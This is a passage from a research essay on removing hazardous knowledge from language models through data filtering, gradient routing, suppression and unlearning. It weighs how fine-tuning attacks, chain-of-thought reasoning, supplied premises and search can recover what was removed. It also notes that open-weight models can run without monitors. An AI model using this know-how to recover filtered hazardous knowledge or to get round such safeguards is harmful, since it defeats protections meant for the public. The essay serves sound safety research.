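- If the label is uncertain, training changes all the parameters.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero for good.

The method tolerates labelling errors because, once the reserved parameters have started to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text about that subject mostly changes those parameters too. To measure this, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the unlabelled text had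 only 0.965 / 144 ≈ 0.7% of its usual effect. If a filter had missed the same text, the text would have had its full effect. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though these are all very small models.

The researchers tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their method removed more knowledge of biology than either filter, and the model's loss on the neighbouring subjects was between those of the two filtered models. But the method made the model slightly worse on general knowledge, as if it had received 5% less training. Both filters slightly improved general knowledge, because a larger share of the training covered it.

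Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering. It took 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal states when it processes unwanted text.

The method offers little protection against premises from other subjects. A biographical dictionary's entry on Ida Venn doesn't resemble text about the Harrow archive, so a model would probably store it in the ordinary parameters and keep it.

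Roland and colleagues used the same idea to give each of several subjects its own removable module, so that one model can serve users with different permissions. A virologist might get the virology module while everyone else uses the model without it. Only people without permission then lose access to the useful knowledge. In a test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language, one training run replaced five separate runs on filtered data.

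Their method also works well when labels are missing. When half of the training data was unlabelled, it left the model as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model is after 60% of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a useful one that overlaps with it heavily.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

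Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put some of the documents that a filter removes to use as negative examples. They again treat medicine as the unwanted subject, and the method works as follows:

1. A classifier ranks the documents by how medical they are, and the researchers remove the highest-ranked ones until these account for 20% of all tokens.
2. The model trains on the remaining text in the usual way.
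3. After every 50 training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which makes their text less likely.

The two kinds of training step keep separate records of their past updates. When they shared these records, the model lost far more biology.

The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns of numbers give the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model, so a developer wants high numbers for medicine and low ones elsewhere. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers an attacker has to fine-tune the model on before it predicts such papers as well as the unfiltered model does.

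| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

An attacker needs over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to overcome suppression as to overcome document filtering alone. This ratio grows with model size, from about 3 at 113 million parameters. Suppression harms the model's knowledge of biology only a little more than filtering does. But the attack still takes only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, so suppression wouldn't stop a determined attacker who had suitable text. On medical questions, however, the suppressed model still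 did worse than the filtered one at the end of the attack.

Suppression lowers the probability of medical text, including text that the model hasn't trained on, whereas filtering only removes examples. Suppression might therefore make a model less likely to state a conclusion that it could deduce from the remaining facts. But the model would still have the premises and might use them if it reasoned aloud. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test this.

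### Which costs researchers have measured

Filtering slightly affects models' performance on general text and standard tests, though *Deep Ignorance* found no effect on its tests of general ability. Performance on neighbouring subjects suffers more, but how much depends on the filter and the test. Rathi and Radford found only a slight drop in biology scores, whereas in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments document filtering clearly raised the loss on biology questions at every model size.

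A model could lose thousands of rare but useful facts without any visible change in its average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a removed fact, and filtering raises the loss on each of those tokens by 3, which makes the right token about 20 times less likely. The average loss then rises by only 0.003, much less than most of the differences in the table above.

Larger models may also lose more useful knowledge when text is discarded. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters for low-quality text and finds that sufficiently large models can learn something useful even from very noisy data. When text is scarce, a developer who removes 20% of it may lose useful knowledge that a larger model could have learned. Tests on small models with plenty of spare text wouldn't show this loss.

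Nobody seems to have measured how filtering affects reasoning that depends on the removed facts. Suppose a historian asks why an army that camped beside a marsh one summer lost half its men without fighting a battle. A model trained without medical text may have learned where the army camped and how many men it lost, but not that mosquitoes carry malaria. It could score as well on a history test as a model trained on unfiltered text and still get this question wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering one subject substantially affects abilities in another and whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data.

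Filtering might also make the remaining facts harder to use. Small networks could use a fact as the second step of a deduction only if their training data included examples that used it that way. Medical articles combine many ordinary facts about chemistry, food and geography. If a filter removes those articles, the model may still learn each fact from other sources but be trained on fewer examples that combine them. That would make both dangerous and harmless deductions harder.

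Researchers could test for both kinds of loss by comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model on two sets of questions from other subjects. Questions in the first set, such as the one about the army, would require one removed fact, while those in the second would require only facts the filter kept. If the filtered model did worse only on the first set, it would probably only be missing facts. If it also did worse on the second, even when it could recall every fact involved, filtering would have damaged its ability to combine what it knows.

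## Supplying the missing fact or the missing reasoning at inference time

Most tests of filtered models ask for an immediate answer and provide no reference material. Few people use models that way now. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have gained a lot by letting models generate intermediate steps before the final answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) lists the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 models among those that do this by default. Users also paste in documents or let the model search for them. A filter can therefore pass the usual tests and still fail in normal use, because the model may deduce the filtered information from facts it still holds or get a missing fact from a user or a search.

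### Writing the bridge down

Once a model has written Ida Venn's name in its chain of thought, the name is part of its input, and the model only has to answer a one-hop question about what Venn designed. The order in which its layers store the two facts therefore no longer matters.

Writing the name also avoids the problem that a network may represent the bridge internally in a form the second hop can't use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) points out that simple two-hop training never requires a network to treat a name it produces as equivalent to the same name in its input. Small networks did better once their training included examples of simply repeating a name they were given. A chain of thought doesn't need this training, because the name the model writes becomes part of its input.

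*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* shows what a small network has to learn to answer two-hop questions without reasoning aloud. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the internal state that represented the bridge in a two-hop question with the state that a different fact about the same entity had produced. Early in training, the network usually failed after this swap, so its representation of an entity still depended on which fact had led to it. The swaps began to work at about the time the network began to answer new two-hop questions. A model that reasons aloud doesn't need a consistent internal representation of Venn, because the written name is the same whichever fact produced it. It also doesn't need a text that uses Fact 2 as a second hop, like the memoir about the mayor's daughter.

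This fits the results of Balesni and colleagues, whose models scored at chance on Russ and Showing when they answered immediately but did well with a chain of thought. Needing a longer chain of facts also protects a filtered fact much less when the model can write out its steps. If a model recalls each fact 90% of the time when asked for it separately, and each written step works like a separate question, it should complete a four-hop chain about 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored near chance on four hops when it had to answer immediately.

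Reasoning aloud also helps when the question only asks where the archive is and doesn't hint that an architect is the link. A model that starts by listing what it knows about the archive may write Fact 1 because it knows little else about the archive.

A developer who deletes only statements of the conclusion should therefore assume that a reasoning model will combine the premises if it can recall them. The model combines them in text, which a provider can monitor, and this is partly why Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a monitor.

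### Recalling a premise that a direct question misses

A filtered fact may still be protected if the model can't recall one of the premises needed to deduce it. Written reasoning also weakens this protection, because it helps models recall individual facts.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked 2,000 factual questions, nearly all requiring only one fact, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. With reasoning on, every model was more likely to give the right answer at least once, however many attempts it had. In one case, the share of questions the model could answer nearly doubled.

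Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and its accuracy rose from 21% to 26% on one set of questions and from 46% to 55% on the other. On the first set, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

Most of the benefit of reasoning comes from recalling related facts. Flash named the wrong person when asked to answer immediately who the tenth king of Nepal was. With reasoning on, it listed the kings and correctly identified the tenth. To test whether the facts themselves help, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from the reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement. An explicit-statement filter leaves nearly all related facts in the training data, so a model that can't immediately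 say what Venn designed may remember after listing Telby's other buildings and their architects.

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate facts that a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that precedes it in the article. It counted as known only if the model usually answered four differently worded questions about it correctly, two in each direction.

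GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning let models trained to reason recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. It helped most with facts from little-read pages, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for facts from popular pages. But even a little-read Wikipedia page is much more prominent than the Harrow newsletter, and a model may never have stored a fact that appeared once in the newsletter.

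These results change the earlier calculation for the invented test, where a model knew both premises for 60% of the questions. Better reasoning could not raise the share of recovered conclusions above 60%, but that limit holds only if reasoning doesn't help the model recall the premises. Suppose the model immediately recalls each premise about 77.5% of the time, independently of the other, so that it recalls both about 60% of the time (0.775²). Suppose also that it has stored all the remaining premises and that reasoning recovers 40% of them. It then recalls each premise 0.775 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 86.5% of the time and both about 75% of the time. If it combines 90% of the pairs it recalls, it recovers 67% of the removed conclusions instead of 54%.

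Reasoning also let models answer questions about 5% to 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. Of these results, this is the closest to recovering a filtered conclusion, because a model may have inferred the missing fact from others. But Calderon and colleagues note that it may also have made an educated guess, or stored the fact in a way their test missed. The leading models had failed to store only about 40 to 110 of the 2,150 facts, so the percentages for those models are based on few cases. The researchers also didn't choose facts that follow from other facts, as a filtered conclusion may do.

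Written reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues had Flash use web search to check each fact in its own reasoning separately. On the harder set of questions, Flash's final answer was right 41% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26% when at least one was false. Harder questions lead to more false facts, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. A filtered model that has lost Fact 1 might invent an architect and confidently name the wrong building. Such errors offer less protection against a user who can check the steps. When the researchers kept only the answers whose reasoning contained correct facts, accuracy on the harder set rose from 27.9% to 31.3%.

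### What training on reasoning adds

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This training can help the model recall stored facts even when it answers immediately.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for correct immediate answers to factual questions. They removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in training. Accuracy rose by a relative average of about 27%, and on questions that people had typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46%. The training seems mainly to have turned correct answers that the models rarely gave into their most likely answers. Before training, the models often needed 16 or 32 attempts to match what they later managed in one or two, and with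 256 attempts they could usually find the same answers.

This suggests that a developer who tests a filtered model before reinforcement learning should sample many answers to each question, because an answer that appears once in 200 attempts may become the model's usual answer later. Sampling could still miss some answers, since training also led the model to answer correctly 6% to 13% of the questions whose answers hadn't appeared in 128 attempts. On the hardest set of questions, though, training made hardly any difference.

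A controlled experiment makes it less likely that such gains come from new information. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on questions about facts it had probably never seen. They tested it on common facts that involved different kinds of relation and that it had previously failed to recall. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions.

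They also found that a prompt could replace much of the missing skill. When the prompt asked only for the answer to questions about medical codes, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 78% and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 scored 54%. When the prompt told them to work through the hierarchy of codes step by step, R1 scored 79% and V3 scored 72%. A user who knows how a subject is organised can therefore sometimes supply the reasoning that a model doesn't produce on its own.

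The evidence that reinforcement learning helps models combine facts is weaker. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions and let it reason before answering. Its score on HotpotQA, a multi-hop question set, rose from 7.5% to 17.0% when answers had to match exactly, but only from 25.5% to 27.6% under more lenient scoring. Most of the exact-match gain therefore probably came from phrasing answers as the test expected. They also found that the trained model often reached the right answer sooner, without visibly better reasoning.

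Training that rewards intermediate reasoning steps may help more. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on chains of one to three medical facts and rewarded for the intermediate steps as well as the answer. On the hardest questions, which needed four or five hops, the model did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who trains a filtered model this way on chains of harmless facts might also make it better at deducing the facts that the filter removed.

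### One missing fact

A model can't reason from a fact it doesn't have, but a user or a search tool can supply the missing fact. The table shows when the chain to the Corn Exchange is complete. The filter removes the conclusion in every row. We assume that the model has learned whatever premises remain, that it may reason aloud, and that no other facts lead to the building.

| Premises also removed | Nothing supplied | Fact 1 supplied | Fact 2 supplied |
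|---|---|---|---|
| None | complete | complete | complete |
| Fact 1 | incomplete | complete | incomplete |
| Fact 2 | incomplete | incomplete | complete |
| Facts 1 and 2 | incomplete | incomplete | incomplete |

Supplying the conclusion itself would produce the right answer in every row, but the model would then only be copying it.

The table shows a weakness in removing as few premises as possible. Doing so preserves the most useful knowledge, but it can leave a derivation only one fact short, and a single document may supply that fact. Removing both facts means someone has to supply both. A topic filter has some advantage here if it removes several premises of the same derivation, though it also removes much else.

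Models don't always combine a supplied fact with what they learned in training. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, first checked that each model could recall one fact, then put a complementary fact in the prompt. For example, a model might be told that Z-man was born on Earth and asked the shape of Z-man's birth planet. On questions about invented organisms, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time with no information and 63% of the time with the complementary fact. It seems to have relied on the prompt alone and chosen "unknown" when the prompt didn't contain the whole answer.

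A stronger instruction, which anyone can add to a prompt, undid much of this effect. When Cheng and colleagues told the model that the supplied information was insufficient and that it should use its own knowledge, the share of "unknown" answers fell back to 24%. That share was close to zero when the prompt contained both facts, so the models still didn't make full use of what they knew.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found a similar weakness with yes-or-no questions about causes. In one prompt, they stated that heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables and asked whether heavy rain improves his health. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered such questions correctly 60% to 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If a model guesses whenever it fails to make the connection, those scores mean it made the connection in only 20%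 to 50% of cases. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score to about 90%.

These premises are odd, and a model might reasonably reject the claim that rain makes anyone eat vegetables. It has no similar reason to reject a dictionary entry that names Venn's building. Accuracy fell close to chance when the supplied fact contradicted what the model had learned, but a filter that only removes a fact leaves no conflicting version in the training data. Both studies also used models that are now at least a year old. The studies are therefore weak evidence that a current model would fail to use a missing fact when given it.

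### Reading the answer from a passage

*Deep Ignorance* tested the easiest case, in which the prompt contains the whole answer. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from their collection of biology papers. Each question was meant to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, but hard for a non-expert without it and trivial with it. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

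The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book test. Filtering had kept the knowledge out of the filtered models' parameters but hadn't affected their ability to read. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text, prevented filtered models from answering correctly even when they were given the abstract. *Deep Ignorance* therefore recommends combining filtering with circuit breaking, though none of the defences it tested withstood a combination of attacks.

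The abstracts made the questions trivial, so the test measures reading more than reasoning. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine one supplied premise with what it already knows to reach a conclusion that no document states. A follow-up could ask a model each question with no passage, with a passage that states one premise, and with a passage that states the answer. It would be especially useful to compare a model trained on topic-filtered data with one whose data was filtered only for explicit statements of the answer. If topic filtering removes most of the premises, a single supplied premise should help the first model much less.

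### Why perfect removal isn't enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this problem would remain even if a developer could remove knowledge perfectly. The paper is mainly about unlearning, but its argument applies equally to filtering, because the most exact form of unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on the unwanted data.

They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In their example, a cat is an animal with ears, eyes and a tail, and a tiger is a big, striped cat. A zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger to stop a model reasoning about tigers, the model still knows what cats are and what "big" and "striped" mean, because it needs those ideas for other animals. A user can define a tiger in the prompt, perhaps under another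 name, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would damage what the model knows about zebras.

If *M* is the original model, *M̂* the model without the removed knowledge, and *x* a question about it, the claim is that for some added text *c*,

*M̂*(*c* + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*)

Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". They conclude that a developer also has to filter the model's inputs and outputs for as long as people use it. They don't expect this filtering to be fully reliable either, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Refusals can also reveal information. If a model explains some chemical recipes but refuses to explain another, the user can infer that the refused one is worth pursuing.

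The paper reports no experiments, so it shows that reintroduction is possible in principle but not how often it works. How easily it works should depend on the length of *c*. A sentence is enough to define a tiger, but rebuilding a whole field that a topic filter has removed might take a textbook, which the model would have to learn from as it read.

Shumailov and colleagues also ask, without answering, who is responsible when a user supplies a small, harmless fact and a model draws a harmful conclusion from it. It could be the user, the model's developer, or whoever built the tool that connected them. The question is hard partly because nobody may have known in advance what the fact would make possible.

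### How much the user gains

One objection is that a user who already has the missing information doesn't need the model. *Deep Ignorance* argues similarly that if a search tool can find the removed text, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little.

The reply is convincing when the document states the answer. Someone with a newsletter that places the archive in the Corn Exchange can read the location for themselves. The model might still help by translating or explaining a technical document, but the open-book questions were meant to be trivial for non-experts who had the abstract, so the user would learn almost nothing new from a correct answer.

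It is weaker when the user has only one of the facts. The model still adds little to a deduction as short as the Harrow example, because someone who knows Fact 1 can look up Venn in a dictionary. But if the conclusion takes five facts and the user has one, the model has to supply the other four and recognise that they belong together. Finding and connecting the facts was much of what made Swanson's discovery about fish oil slow, even though every article he needed was in print.

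Users may not have to know which fact is missing, because they can paste in a whole biographical dictionary and let the model find the relevant entry. A model with a search tool can go further, because if it has learned Fact 1, it can use that fact to search for Ida Venn. A person with the same tool who had never heard of Venn would not know to do this.

What matters is the difference the model makes:

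added benefit = success with the documents and the model − success with the documents alone

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of people find the answer when a document states it, and 95% do with a model's help, a gain of 5 percentage points. If the document gives only one of the five links needed to reach the answer, perhaps 5% succeed alone and 60% with the model, a gain of 55 points. None of these studies compared people working with and without a filtered model, but the example shows why a filtered model's high score on an open-book test could matter far less than a much lower score with only one link supplied.

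### A separate knowledge base for trusted users

A filtered model's ability to use supplied documents can also be an advantage. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge out of a model's parameters and put it in a separate database, which the model could search only for trusted users. A trusted virologist would regain access to much of the filtered knowledge, while untrusted users would get the same model without the database.

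Like the removable modules that Roland and colleagues train, a database that only approved users can search confines the loss of knowledge to people without permission. A database is probably simpler to maintain, since a provider can add or withdraw a document without retraining anything, but the model may use it less well than a module. The open-book results show that a filtered model can find an answer in an abstract, but a virologist needs a model that can combine many papers with a general understanding of biology, some of which the filter may have removed.

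The arrangement works only if the provider controls the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to their own database, including one built from the published papers that the filter removed from the training data. Even with a closed model, the provider has to decide whom to trust and keep the database from leaking. It also has to check what the model can deduce without the database, since restricting access to a document doesn't protect a conclusion that follows from facts the model has already learned.
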